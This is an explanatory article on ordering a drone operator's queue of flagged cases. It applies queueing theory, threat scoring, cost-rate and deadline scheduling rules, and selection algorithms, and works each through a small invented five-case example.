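# How to Order an Operator's Queue of Flagged Cases: Scheduling and Triage for People Supervising Many Drones

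## How a queue of flagged cases forms and why its order matters

When one operator supervises many drones, perception software handles most of what the sensors pick up and refers the rest to the operator as flagged cases. These are inputs that look suspicious or that the software cannot classify with enough confidence. The operator answers them one at a time, and any that arrive in the meantime wait. Scheduling, or triage, means choosing which waiting case the operator answers next. Researchers have proposed rules that prioritize the most threatening case, the one with the nearest deadline, or the one where a human answer is most valuable.

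The order matters because an answer can come too late. A flagged vehicle may reach a checkpoint or drive out of view before the operator looks at the drone's picture. A case's deadline is the moment after which an answer no longer changes what happens. If the deadline passes without an answer, the system takes a default action, such as leaving the object alone or treating it as hostile.

### The operator as a server

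In supervisory control, a person sets goals and the automation aboard each vehicle works out how to meet them. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, say the operator steps in either when the automation performs below standard or when a decision calls for human judgement, such as whether a target is the right one to designate. Flagged cases are of the second kind, and they are likely to take up a growing part of the job. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that software can do most of the plain monitoring, so operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with novel problems.

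People can switch quickly between complex tasks but solve only one at a time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) conclude in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that any series of tasks requiring real thought will form a queue.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, therefore fits the situation well, with the cases as customers and the operator as the server. *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2014 article by three US Navy researchers in Mobility Engineering Technology, applies the theory to a simulation in which one operator defends an oil platform with a team of air, surface and underwater vehicles. When a surface vehicle reaches an unknown contact, the operator opens a picture and decides whether the contact is friend or foe. If it is a foe, a new task joins the queue, because the operator must then send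 an underwater vehicle to attack it.

The length of the queue depends on how often cases arrive and how long the operator needs to answer each one (the review time). The arrival rate multiplied by the mean review time is the utilisation, the share of the operator's time that arriving work would fill. If a case arrives every 80 seconds on average and takes 40 seconds to review, utilisation is 0.5.

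The simplest queue model assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary at random around their mean (following an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones rare), and that every case waits its turn however long that takes. Then

mean wait = mean review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation).

With a mean review time of 40 seconds, the formula gives these values:

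| Utilisation | Average gap between arrivals | Mean wait before review | Share of time with two or more cases waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 s | 40 s | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 57 s | 93 s | 34% |
| 0.9 | 44 s | 360 s | 73% |
| 0.95 | 42 s | 760 s | 86% |

Raising utilisation from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 1.8 times as many cases and makes the wait nine times as long. The last column matters for scheduling because the order can only be chosen when at least two cases are waiting. A sorting rule would have nothing to sort most of the time at a utilisation of 0.5, but it would apply nearly three quarters of the time at 0.9. Once utilisation reaches 1, the queue has no stable average length and grows for as long as the load lasts.

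The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly 40 seconds, the waits would be half as long. If cases came in bunches, as they might when several drones reach the same village together, the waits would be longer. In both cases, waits would still climb steeply near full load. Temple, Savla and Frazzoli (2008), in *Humans-in-the-Loop Target Classification*, found the same climb in a model where drones film targets that appear at random places and operators watch the video until they can classify each target as lethal or benign. With many more drones than operators, the wait under heavy load grows in proportion to 1/(1 − utilisation). With only one drone per operator, it grows with the square of that quantity, because an operator who has finished one target must also wait for the drone to fly to the next. Spare drones remove this flight delay, after which the operator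 is the bottleneck and more drones do not shorten the wait.

The simple formula also assumes that review time stays the same whatever the load, which overstates how much an operator can handle. According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies had found that performance drops markedly once people are busy more than 70% of the time. Temple and colleagues found that if reviews slow steeply enough under pressure, the highest sustainable utilisation is below 1. Above that limit, the backlog keeps growing because more load slows each review and slower reviews add to the load. If the limit were 0.7, an operator loaded to 0.63 would face the kind of queue that the simple formula predicts at 0.9. Temple and colleagues recommend giving an overloaded operator a break even while targets are waiting.

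### How many vehicles one person can handle

The usual measure of an operator's capacity is fan-out, the number of vehicles that one person can control effectively. It rests on two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. In its original form,

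fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If each drone can operate alone for 360 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise 10 drones, a fan-out of 10. While the first drone operates alone, the operator has time to attend to the other nine.

Ten such drones, however, fill the operator's time completely, which is a utilisation of exactly 1. The formula holds only if the drones ask for help in perfect rotation, each at the moment the previous one is done. Nehme and Cummings list this among its assumptions, along with an operator who never idles while a vehicle needs attention and who always turns to the right one. Real requests collide. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

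fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If each of the drones above also waits 80 seconds for attention, fan-out falls from 10 to 4. Waiting time rises with the number of drones, so the formula cannot predict an exact team size, and Cummings and Mitchell offer it only as an upper limit.

In an experiment to test how much waiting time changes the formula's predictions, 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each participant had one of four levels of automated help and completed an easier and a harder half-hour session. Including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of help. These percentages are rough because there were only three people at each level.

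Vehicles waited in the queue for an average of 35 seconds while the operator was busy with another vehicle, but waits averaged 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that a vehicle needed attention. Sorting the queue can shorten only the first kind of wait. A system that flags its own cases should reduce the second kind, since requests appear on the operator's screen. However, an object that the software wrongly passes as harmless never enters the queue, so no ordering rule can bring it forward.

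### What one operator supervises now

Most military drones still need at least one operator each. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) describes an American model with at least one trained operator per drone for all but the most basic tasks. In a US test that January, one person designated the targets and software coordinated four drones. In Ukraine, one unit using the company Swarmer's software usually flies three drones at a time, others fly up to eight, and tests have used 25, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Swarmer's founder told Defense One (2025) that the software cuts a mission's crew from nine people to three. Three people flying three drones is still one person per drone, although only one of them is the drone operator.

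Much larger ratios of drones to operators appear in trials and announcements. Robert Tollast, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, argues in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) that one person can reliably control 100 drones today, but adds that swarms have not appeared on Ukraine's battlefields on any meaningful scale. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports that the Chinese state company CETC claims 96 drones under one person. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) cites a Chinese state television report of a test with more than 200.

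The best-documented large case is a US field exercise of November 2021, in which two commanders took turns directing a mixed swarm of ground and air robots through a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. Only 3.2% of their 12,181 estimates of the commanders' workload fell in the overload range. But the hostiles, bystanders and bombs were printed codes that the robots read and looked up in a table to choose a response, so the commanders had no doubtful pictures to judge. A swarm of 100 can produce an almost empty queue if its perception software hardly ever needs help, whereas four drones over a crowded street could flag more cases than one person can handle. Hunt and colleagues note that there is no universal limit, because fan-out varies with the task, the interface and the behaviour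 of the swarm.

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, the American programme that aims to raise the ratio of drones to operators, with up to $100 million in prizes. In the Defense Innovation Unit's launch notice, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), a general asks for software that takes plain-language orders stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities. Those are priorities that a person gives to machines. The notice does not address the separate design problem of the order in which machines should refer uncertain cases to a person. Neither does the department's progress report of 19 November, as described in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), though the results of the challenge will become public when it ends. Richard Drake comes closest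 in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), where he lists prioritising alerts among the control software's jobs but names no product or rule. None of these accounts describes a fielded tool for ordering referrals.

### What a change of order can and cannot do

Two simple orders serve as baselines. First-in-first-out takes cases in the order they arrived, while shortest-job-first takes whichever case has the shortest expected review time next. Neither makes the operator faster, and a new order mostly just moves delay from one case to another.

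Suppose two cases are waiting, one that needs 30 seconds and one that needs 20. If the operator takes the longer one first, the shorter one waits 30 seconds. If the operator takes the shorter one first, the longer one waits 20. Shortest-job-first therefore cuts the total wait from 30 seconds to 20. The same reasoning, applied to one neighbouring pair after another, shows that it gives the lowest average wait for any batch of cases. But if each case's wait is multiplied by its own review time, the results add up to 600 in either order. This weighted sum is the same in every order for a batch of any size, provided that the operator works without pauses and finishes each case before starting the next, so any reduction for short cases is matched by an equal increase for long ones.

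In practice, the order can change the total work somewhat. Nehme and Cummings note that an operator needs time to reorient when moving between unlike tasks, so grouping similar cases takes less work than switching back and forth between different kinds.

Order matters much more when cases have deadlines. Suppose the 30-second case expires after 60 seconds and the 20-second case after 40. If the operator starts with the longer case, the shorter one is finished at 50 seconds, ten seconds too late for the answer to be of use. If the operator starts with the shorter case, the two are finished at 20 and 50 seconds, both in time. The swap saves only ten seconds of waiting, but it also saves an answer that may matter a great deal. A good order therefore makes the cases with time to spare wait while the operator handles those about to expire.

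Expiry also changes what happens under overload. In the simple model, an operator with a utilisation above 1 falls further and further behind. When cases can expire, the queue stops growing, but some cases go unanswered whatever the operator does, and the order determines which ones. Temple and colleagues left such vanishing targets for future work, and the formula for the mean wait holds only if every case stays until its turn.

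### Five waiting cases

The rules are easiest to compare on a small, invented example. Five cases, A to E, are waiting at time 0, and no others arrive. For each case, the software gives a probability that the object is hostile. The system incurs one loss if it ignores a hostile object and another if it treats a harmless object as hostile, both in arbitrary units. The operator's answer counts only if the review is finished by the deadline. Review times are known exactly, and the operator's answers are always right.

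| Case | Probability hostile | Loss if missed | Loss if wrongly treated as hostile | Review time | Deadline | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 100 | 100 | 30 s | 60 s | Treat as hostile |
| B | 0.50 | 60 | 60 | 60 s | 180 s | Either (a tie) |
| C | 0.10 | 100 | 20 | 20 s | 40 s | Ignore |
| D | 0.30 | 80 | 80 | 40 s | 100 s | Ignore |
| E | 0.02 | 50 | 50 | 35 s | 35 s | Ignore |

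The default action is the one with the lower expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by the probability of incurring it. For case C, the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10 for ignoring the object and 0.90 × 20 = 18 for treating it as hostile, so the system ignores it unless the operator answers in time. For case B, the expected loss is 30 for either action.

No order lets the operator answer all five cases in time. E takes 35 seconds and expires after 35, so the operator would have to start with it. C could then be finished at 55 seconds at the earliest, 15 seconds past its deadline.

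## Ordering by threat

The most obvious order puts the most dangerous case first. It comes from air defence, where crews often face more aircraft than they can deal with at once. They begin with threat evaluation, which means judging whether each aircraft is hostile and ranking the aircraft by how dangerous they are.

### What goes into a threat score

Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, divide the judgement of threat into capability (the ability to do damage) and intent (the will to do it). Capability is fairly easy to assess, but intent is much harder because it exists only in another person's mind and the clues to it may be scattered over a wide area and a long time.

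Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, adds proximity and lists the evidence a warship's crew would use for all three. An aircraft looks more hostile if it fails to answer an electronic identify-friend-or-foe challenge, switches on its fire-control radar or leaves its expected flight path. Proximity is calculated from geometry. Suppose an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second will pass 2 km from the ship after another 10 km of flight. It will reach its closest point in 50 seconds, and if it then turned sharply towards the ship, it would need another 10 seconds to reach it. Hammond adds the two to get the time before hit, here 60 seconds.

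The simplest way to turn such evidence into a ranking is a set of if-then rules. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) gives two extreme examples. An aircraft is a low threat if it is distant, slow, high-flying, of a less lethal type and on a reconnaissance mission, and a high threat if it is close, fast, low-flying, of a very lethal type and on a strike mission. The software interpolates between these extremes.

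How much each factor should count is open to dispute. In the simulation in *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026), a very close cargo aircraft that intends to attack outranks a distant Su-27 fighter. The scenario is rough, with A-10 attack aircraft flying at Mach 2.5, about four times their real top speed, but the ranking is reasonable if software can recognise that intent. Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, leave out transport aircraft on the grounds that they pose no direct threat.

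A weighted sum gives finer distinctions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Three-Dimensional Dynamic UAV Threat Assessment Using Approach Directionality and Historical-Trend Correction*, score small drones that approach protected sites. They add up five weighted terms: the drone's type, its closing speed, its distance, the difference in altitude, and how fast it is climbing or descending towards the site's level. Then they multiply the sum by

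1 − γ + γ × D,

where D is 1 for a drone heading straight at the site and 0 for one flying across or away, and γ sets how much direction matters. With γ at 0.5, a drone with a basic score of 0.7 that is flying across drops to 0.35, while one with 0.6 that is heading straight in stays at 0.6.

Sensor noise can make drones with similar scores repeatedly swap ranks. Zhang and colleagues therefore blend each new score with the previous one, giving the new score more weight when a drone's direction relative to the site is changing. In their simulations, this greatly reduced needless rank changes with little loss of accuracy or speed.

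A drone may threaten one site and not another, so the score must also account for the value of what is at risk. In their 2008 design, Roux and van Vuuren give each defended asset a weight for its importance to the mission, multiply the aircraft's threat to each asset by that weight, and add the results. Suppose a command post has a weight of 0.8 and a bridge 0.2. An aircraft with a threat value of 0.9 for the bridge and 0.1 for the post scores 0.26. Another, with 0.1 for the bridge and 0.5 for the post, scores 0.42 and ranks higher.

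Roux and van Vuuren also propose a version based on the probabilities that the aircraft is hostile, that it will attack, that its weapon will hit, and that a hit will put the asset out of action. Using probabilities avoids the common mistake of adding quantities with different units, such as metres and seconds. But estimating them requires detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and tactics, which enemies keep secret.

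Hammond works through a small case. The chance that a target is capable of attack is 0.9. If it is capable, the chance of hostile intent is 0.7, and if not, 0.2. A target with both is certainly a threat, one with capability alone is a threat with probability 0.1, and one with intent alone with probability 0.2. The total is

0.9 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.661.

A single probability may not show how much evidence the software has. A value of 0.5 can mean strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. Hammond prefers evidential networks, which can leave part of the belief unassigned to represent ignorance, although their mathematics is harder.

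The order of a queue should reflect the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. *Threat-Based Resource Allocation Strategy for Target Tracking in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2023) distinguishes threat, a value between 0 and 1 that describes an object's current relation to an asset, from risk, the loss the object is predicted to cause. For a flagged case, the natural threat score combines the two by multiplying the probability that the object is hostile by the loss if it is hostile and the system ignores it.

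This score leaves out urgency, which many air-defence scores include through distance or time to arrival. When a score combines threat and urgency, an operator cannot tell from it whether a case ranks high because it is dangerous or because it is about to expire. These cases need different handling, because a dangerous case with an hour to spare can wait.

### The cost of delay per unit of review time

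Sorting by threat score alone ignores how long each review takes. A case that takes ten minutes to review delays every case behind it, and several quicker, lower-scoring cases might together matter more.

Suppose every waiting case costs a fixed amount per second until the operator has answered it. Call this the case's cost rate, and take two neighbours in the queue, i and j, with cost rates cᵢ and cⱼ and review times pᵢ and pⱼ. Swapping them changes nothing for the cases ahead, and nothing for those behind, because the pair takes the same total time either way. If i goes first, j waits an extra pᵢ seconds, at a cost of cⱼ × pᵢ. If j goes first, i waits an extra pⱼ seconds, at a cost of cᵢ × pⱼ. So i should go first when cⱼ × pᵢ is less than cᵢ × pⱼ, which is the same as

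cᵢ ÷ pᵢ > cⱼ ÷ pⱼ.

If the queue is not sorted by cost rate divided by review time, from highest to lowest, at least one neighbouring pair is in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the total cost. Repeating the swaps sorts the whole queue. This is Smith's rule, which W. E. Smith published in 1956. *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) builds a chapter around it. When every case has the same cost rate, the rule reduces to shortest-job-first.

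In the example, case B has a threat score of 30 and needs 60 seconds, while case D has a score of 24 and needs 40 seconds. If each case adds a penalty equal to its threat score for every second until it is finished, handling B first gives a total penalty of 30 × 60 + 24 × 100 = 4,200. Handling D first gives 24 × 40 + 30 × 100 = 3,960, so the less threatening case should go first.

Dividing the threat score by review time requires a score of 0.6 to represent twice the loss of a score of 0.3, whereas sorting by score only requires the cases to be in the right order. An expected loss meets this requirement, but a weighted sum whose weights someone chose by judgement does not. Such a sum may rank cases sensibly and still give a poor order once divided by review time.

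Smith's rule covers a fixed batch with known review times. When cases keep arriving and review times are random, its counterpart is the cμ rule, where c is the cost rate and μ, the service rate, is 1 divided by the mean review time. The product cμ is therefore the same ratio as in Smith's rule. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) explains that always serving the case with the highest product minimises the average cost if review times follow an exponential distribution and each cost rate stays constant. In this form, the rule requires the operator to break off a review whenever a higher-ranked case arrives. The model assumes that switching takes no time, but a real operator loses time reorienting, so it may be better to apply the ranking only when a review ends.

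### Letting rank rise with age

Fixed ranks can leave the lowest-ranked cases waiting indefinitely, a problem called starvation. In the earlier example of an operator with a utilisation of 0.9, cases wait 360 seconds on average under first-in-first-out. Suppose two-thirds of those cases are high-ranked and always go ahead of the rest, though the operator still finishes each review before starting another. In the simple queue model, the mean wait falls to 90 seconds for high-ranked cases and rises to 900 seconds for low-ranked ones. If high-ranked cases alone filled the operator's time, the operator might never get to the others.

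Constant cost rates cause part of this problem, because under them the twentieth minute of waiting counts no more than the first. *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (Van Mieghem, 1995) lets the cost rate grow with the time since a case arrived. Its generalised cμ rule is to serve the case with the highest product of current cost rate and service rate. Within each class of similar cases, the oldest goes first.

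Suppose a high-ranked case costs a steady 6 units per minute of waiting, while a low-ranked one starts at 1 unit per minute and rises by 1 with each minute it waits. If both take equally long to review, the low-ranked case reaches equal priority after five minutes and then moves ahead, however many high-ranked cases have arrived since. If it takes half as long to review, it reaches equal priority after two minutes. The cost rate must rise far enough for this to work. If it levelled off at 4, a low-ranked case could still wait indefinitely when reviews take equally long.

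A simpler remedy, accumulating priority, starts every case at zero and adds points as it waits, faster for some classes than for others. If urgent cases gain five points a minute and routine ones gain one, a routine case that has waited ten minutes ranks above any urgent case that has waited less than two. *LookAhead* (Gurushankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have used this scheme to study waiting times without attaching a cost to the delay. The scheme prevents starvation, but somebody still has to choose the rates.

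The generalised cμ rule is better justified when the operator is very busy. Van Mieghem (1995) argued that its cost approaches the lowest possible as utilisation nears 1. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) found that Van Mieghem had asserted one key step without proof, and they supplied a proof under a somewhat stronger condition on how costs grow. Their paper is mainly about a version of the rule that corrects for cases a model has misclassified.

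The rule can do badly at ordinary loads because it accounts only for the present penalty for delay. Li and colleagues give the example of jobs that carry no penalty until a deadline and a large one afterwards. The generalised rule moves these jobs up only once they are late, but a flagged case needs attention before then.

Their remedy is to rank each case by its expected cost rate some time in the future. The distance to look ahead is random, with an average of

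1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate),

where both rates refer to that class of cases. This is how long such a case would spend waiting and under review, on average, if the operator handled no other kind. With 40-second reviews, it is 80 seconds when the class fills half the operator's time and 400 seconds when it fills nine-tenths. In the first situation, a case 80 seconds from its deadline already carries 37% of its full late penalty in the ranking. In the second it carries 82%, so the operator starts on it earlier when the queue is likely to be long.

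In simulations by Li and colleagues, this rule had lower costs than all the earlier rules they tried. Gurushankar and colleagues then studied two classes of cases, one with a rising cost rate and one with a constant rate. They proved that the rule is optimal at any sustainable load among policies that give each case a score that never falls as it ages. It is unknown whether a more complicated policy could do better.

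### The five cases ranked by threat

In the example, multiplying each probability of hostility by the loss if missed gives these scores:

| Case | Threat score | Review time | Threat score per second of review | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 30 s | 3.17 | 60 s |
| B | 30 | 60 s | 0.50 | 180 s |
| D | 24 | 40 s | 0.60 | 100 s |
| C | 10 | 20 s | 0.50 | 40 s |
| E | 1 | 35 s | 0.03 | 35 s |

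An operator who orders cases by threat score alone finishes A at 30 seconds and B at 90, both in time. D would be finished at 130 seconds, 30 seconds after its deadline, and C and E would have expired well before then.

Dividing by review time moves D ahead of B. The operator finishes A at 30 seconds, D at 70 and B at 130, all before their deadlines. B and C have the same ratio, but C has expired by the time the operator would have to choose between them.

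The one extra answer is partly luck. Smith's rule assumes that every second of waiting does harm, but in this example waiting does no harm until the deadline. If D had expired at 60 seconds instead of 100, putting it second would not have got it answered in time. Dividing by review time favours quick cases, which often helps when time is short, but the resulting order does not depend on which case will expire next.

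### Threatening but already clear

The main weakness of both rankings is that they put A first. The software gives A a 95% chance of being hostile and will treat it as hostile if nobody answers. In 19 out of 20 such cases, the operator would spend 30 seconds confirming what the system would have done anyway. Handling A first also rules out C, which the operator must start within the first 20 seconds. By contrast, the software gives B even odds of being hostile, so the operator would reverse either default half the time.

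Ordering the queue by threat misuses the score, which was designed to help decide which aircraft to engage in air defence. For that decision, an aircraft that is both dangerous and clearly hostile belongs at the top. A queue of flagged cases instead allocates an operator's attention, which is most useful where the operator's answer could change the outcome.

*Adaptive Search for Multi-Class Targets with Heterogeneous Importance* (Mu, Newstadt and colleagues, 2015) addresses a similar problem, how to divide a limited sensing budget among many locations when only a few contain targets. It ranks each location by multiplying the square root of its expected importance by the remaining uncertainty (the variance of the estimated signal). A location with an importance of 100 and a variance of 0.01 scores 0.1, so it ranks below one with an importance of 25 and a variance of 0.04, which scores 0.2.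 In simulations, policies of this kind measured important targets more accurately than an earlier policy that ignored importance, but measured unimportant ones less accurately. The uncertainty in the study was about signal strength, not whether an object was hostile, but the method shows how a very important target can move down the list once the system knows enough about it.

Ranking by threat is right for a queue of questions only when the system may never act against an object without a person's approval. The system's default is then to ignore every object, however hostile it looks. Case A would go unopposed unless the operator answered in time, so its threat score of 95 would equal the expected loss that a correct answer could prevent.

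## Ordering by deadline when review times are uncertain

Under earliest deadline first, the operator always takes the waiting case that will expire soonest, regardless of its threat level.

If every case is already waiting and the review times are known, reviewing cases in deadline order meets every deadline whenever any order can. To see why, suppose some order meets every deadline but puts a case with a later deadline directly before one with an earlier deadline. If we swap the two, the case that moves forward finishes sooner, so it is still on time. The case that moves back finishes when the pair used to finish, which was early enough for the earlier deadline and so is early enough for the later one. All other cases finish when they did before. Repeating such swaps puts the whole queue in deadline order without making any case late.

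Software can also use this to test quickly for overload. It goes through the queue in deadline order, adding up the review times. If the running total exceeds the deadline of the case just added, no order can meet every deadline. In the five-case example, that happens at the second case, C.

The guarantee does not extend to cases that arrive later. Suppose the only waiting case takes 60 seconds and expires after 200, and the operator starts it at once. Ten seconds later, an urgent case arrives that takes 20 seconds and expires in 30. If the operator finishes the long case first, they will finish the urgent one 40 seconds too late. They could have finished both in time by waiting ten seconds before starting, but they could not have known that the urgent case was coming.

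### How one case can make the rest late

Deadline order works badly once the operator has more work than they have time to do. The table shows when the operator finishes each of the five cases under three versions of the rule.

| Case | Deadline | Plain deadline order | Skipping cases that can no longer finish in time | Leaving out E from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 35 s | 35 s | 35 s | – |
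| C | 40 s | 55 s (late) | – | 20 s |
| A | 60 s | 85 s (late) | – | 50 s |
| D | 100 s | 125 s (late) | 75 s | 90 s |
| B | 180 s | 185 s (late) | 135 s | 150 s |

An operator who works in plain deadline order spends just over three minutes on the five reviews, and only the answer to E, the least threatening case, arrives in time to count. Each late review delays the next one, which computer scientists call the domino effect.

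A simple check can keep one late case from making the rest late: before each review, the software skips any case that the operator can no longer finish in time. After E, it skips C and A, which leaves enough time for D and B. But the check doesn't rule out E, because the operator could still have finished it in time when the review began. Skipping E instead would let the operator answer all the others in time.

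Database researchers studied the same problem with computer processors instead of a person. Haritsa, Livny and Carey (1991), in *Earliest Deadline Scheduling for Real-Time Database Systems*, simulated a database that discards any request still unfinished at its deadline. Deadline order missed fewer deadlines than any other fixed rule they tried at normal loads, but more than a random ranking at heavy loads. Under deadline order, a new request usually starts near the bottom and rises only as its deadline approaches, when too little time remains to finish it. A random ranking gives some requests a high rank from the moment they arrive, and those usually finish.

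The size of the drop may differ for a drone operator, who normally completes one review before starting another, whereas the processors in that simulation could switch between half-finished requests. The cause is the same in both settings, because working in deadline order uses time on work that expires before it is complete.

Random order began to outperform deadline order when about 25% of requests were missing their deadlines in one workload, but only at about 50% in another, so switching rules at a fixed level of overload would be unreliable. Haritsa and colleagues instead divided the requests into two groups. The system served a protected group first, in deadline order, and then the rest in random order. The software enlarged the protected group while nearly all the requests in it were finishing on time and shrank it when they were not. Over the whole range of loads, more than 90% of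 the protected requests met their deadlines, while fewer than 10% of the rest did. The method does not need an estimate of how long each request will take, so it could be useful where review times are hard to predict.

They then gave the requests different values. When the values were spread evenly from 50 to 150, deadline order preserved the most value at normal loads because it completed almost everything. At heavy loads, taking the most valuable request first did much better. An extended version of their method filled the protected group with the more valuable requests and came close to the better of the two rules at each load.

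### Choosing which cases to leave

When an operator is overloaded, the software must therefore choose which cases to leave out before it orders the rest. Once it has chosen a set that the operator can finish on time, it can sort the cases by deadline, because deadline order will work if any order does. *The Art of Staying Ahead of Deadlines* (2024) credits this observation to Eugene Lawler and J. Michael Moore. The remaining problem is to find the set of cases that brings the greatest total reward within the time available, where the reward for each case is the value of answering it on time.

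If all answers are worth the same, the Moore–Hodgson algorithm finds the largest set of cases that can be finished on time. It adds cases one at a time in deadline order. Whenever the newest case would finish late, it drops the case with the longest review time among those chosen so far. In the example, it adds E and then C. C would finish late, so it drops E, which takes 35 seconds to review, compared with 20 for C. All the remaining cases then finish on time.

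Unequal rewards make the problem harder. Jansen, Schumacher and Wambsganz (2026), in *Compressing the Lawler-Moore Dynamic Program for Weighted Tardy Jobs*, note that this version is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large instance. When all the cases share one deadline, it is the same as the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag of limited size.

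The standard method, which Lawler and Moore published in 1969, again takes the cases in deadline order. For each possible total review time, it records the highest reward that any set of the cases considered so far can earn without missing a deadline. It can leave each new case out or, if the case would still finish by its deadline, add it to the end of one of these sets.

If the threat scores are used as rewards, E is worth 1, C 10, A 95, D 24 and B 30. After the method considers E and C, the table holds E alone (35 seconds, reward 1) and C alone (20 seconds, reward 10), but not E followed by C, because C would finish at 55 seconds, past its deadline. A can follow C, for a reward of 105 in 50 seconds, but it cannot follow E, because it would finish five seconds late. After all five cases, the best entry is C, A, D and B, with a reward of 159 in 150 seconds.

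The number of steps is roughly the number of cases multiplied by the latest deadline in seconds. Twenty cases with deadlines up to ten minutes away need about 12,000 steps, which take a computer a fraction of a second. The faster version by Jansen and colleagues helps when there are more cases than units of time before the last deadline, and no operator's queue is that long. The difficulty for a drone operator is knowing the rewards, the deadlines, the review times and the cases that have not yet arrived.

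According to *Value vs Deadline Scheduling in Overload Conditions*, no rule can always collect the greatest possible value from an overloaded queue without knowing future arrivals. Suppose a case worth 10 will take a minute to review and will expire unless the operator starts it now. A case worth 100 may appear five seconds later with an equally tight deadline. Starting the first case is the better choice only if the second never arrives, which the operator can't know in advance. Software can recompute the selection each time a case arrives, but it can't recover the time the operator has already spent.

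### Changing the deadlines instead of the order

A drone's flight partly determines when its operator must look, so software can sometimes prevent a conflict between two cases. Ortiz and Langbort (2011), in *On Multi-UAV Scheduling for Human Operator Target Identification*, studied an operator who uses video from two drones to classify targets as friend or foe, without knowing in advance where the targets are. The operator has one screen, and software chooses which drone's video it shows. Each target needs a fixed, uninterrupted viewing time, so the software adjusts the drones' speeds to keep viewings from overlapping.

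In the simulations, the drones normally flew at 25 metres per second but could fly at 20 to 35. Each camera covered 45 metres of ground along the flight path, and each target needed two seconds on the screen. Suppose both drones are 104 metres from their next targets. At normal speed, both targets come into view after 3.3 seconds and leave it after 5.1. The operator has 1.8 seconds to see both targets, which is less than the two seconds needed for one.

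Suppose one drone flies at 35 metres per second until its target is in view and then slows to 20, while the other flies at 20 throughout. The first drone's target appears after 2.3 seconds, and the second drone's target stays in view until 6.3 seconds. That leaves four seconds, exactly enough for two consecutive viewings.

The software finds the speeds with a linear program, a method for finding the best values within linear limits. It picks the speeds that end the later viewing soonest while still giving each target its two seconds. This keeps the slower drone from falling far behind. Ortiz and Langbort proved that the operator misses no target if successive targets on each drone's route are far enough apart, which is about 148 metres with these values.

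They compared the linear program with always using the simple fast-then-slow pattern. Each simulated mission had ten targets per drone and succeeded only if every target got its full viewing time. They ran two sets of 50 missions, which differed in how widely the targets could be spaced. The linear program succeeded in every mission, while the simple pattern succeeded in 72% of one set and 76% of the other. The simple pattern let the drones reach positions where two targets needed the screen at the same time, and in one failed mission a target got only 0.65 seconds. The linear program also finished the successful missions about 5% to 7% sooner.

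A crowded street would violate the conditions for this guarantee, since targets there may be a few metres apart. The guarantee also covers only two drones and assumes a known viewing time. Ortiz Rubiano's (2012) dissertation, *On-line task scheduling and trajectory planning techniques for reconnaissance missions*, removes the assumption of a known viewing time. The operator signals when an inspection is over, and the drones manoeuvre so that it can last as long as necessary. He used simulated human responses to evaluate the benefit of cueing the operator.

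Changing how a drone flies can extend a deadline only when the drone's own movement causes that deadline. If a vehicle will reach a checkpoint in 40 seconds, having the drone circle overhead keeps the vehicle in view longer but doesn't give the operator more time to answer.

### Review times that nobody knows in advance

Many scheduling models assume that the time a person needs is known. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites one by Cai and colleagues (2022), which schedules human help for robots that could finish their tasks alone but more slowly. Search times in drone experiments vary too much for this assumption. In *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling*, Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings (2010) found that the times people spent searching for targets in simulated missions fitted a log-normal distribution, in which most searches are fairly short but a few take several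 times as long.

These long searches can cause missed deadlines in a plan that looks safe on average. Suppose case C's review time is log-normally distributed, with a mean of 20 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6 in its natural logarithm. Half of reviews would take less than 17 seconds, but about 16% would take more than 30 and 5% more than 45. The four-case plan above leaves A and D only ten seconds to spare. If C takes 31 seconds, both will miss their deadlines by one second, even if every other review takes as long as expected.

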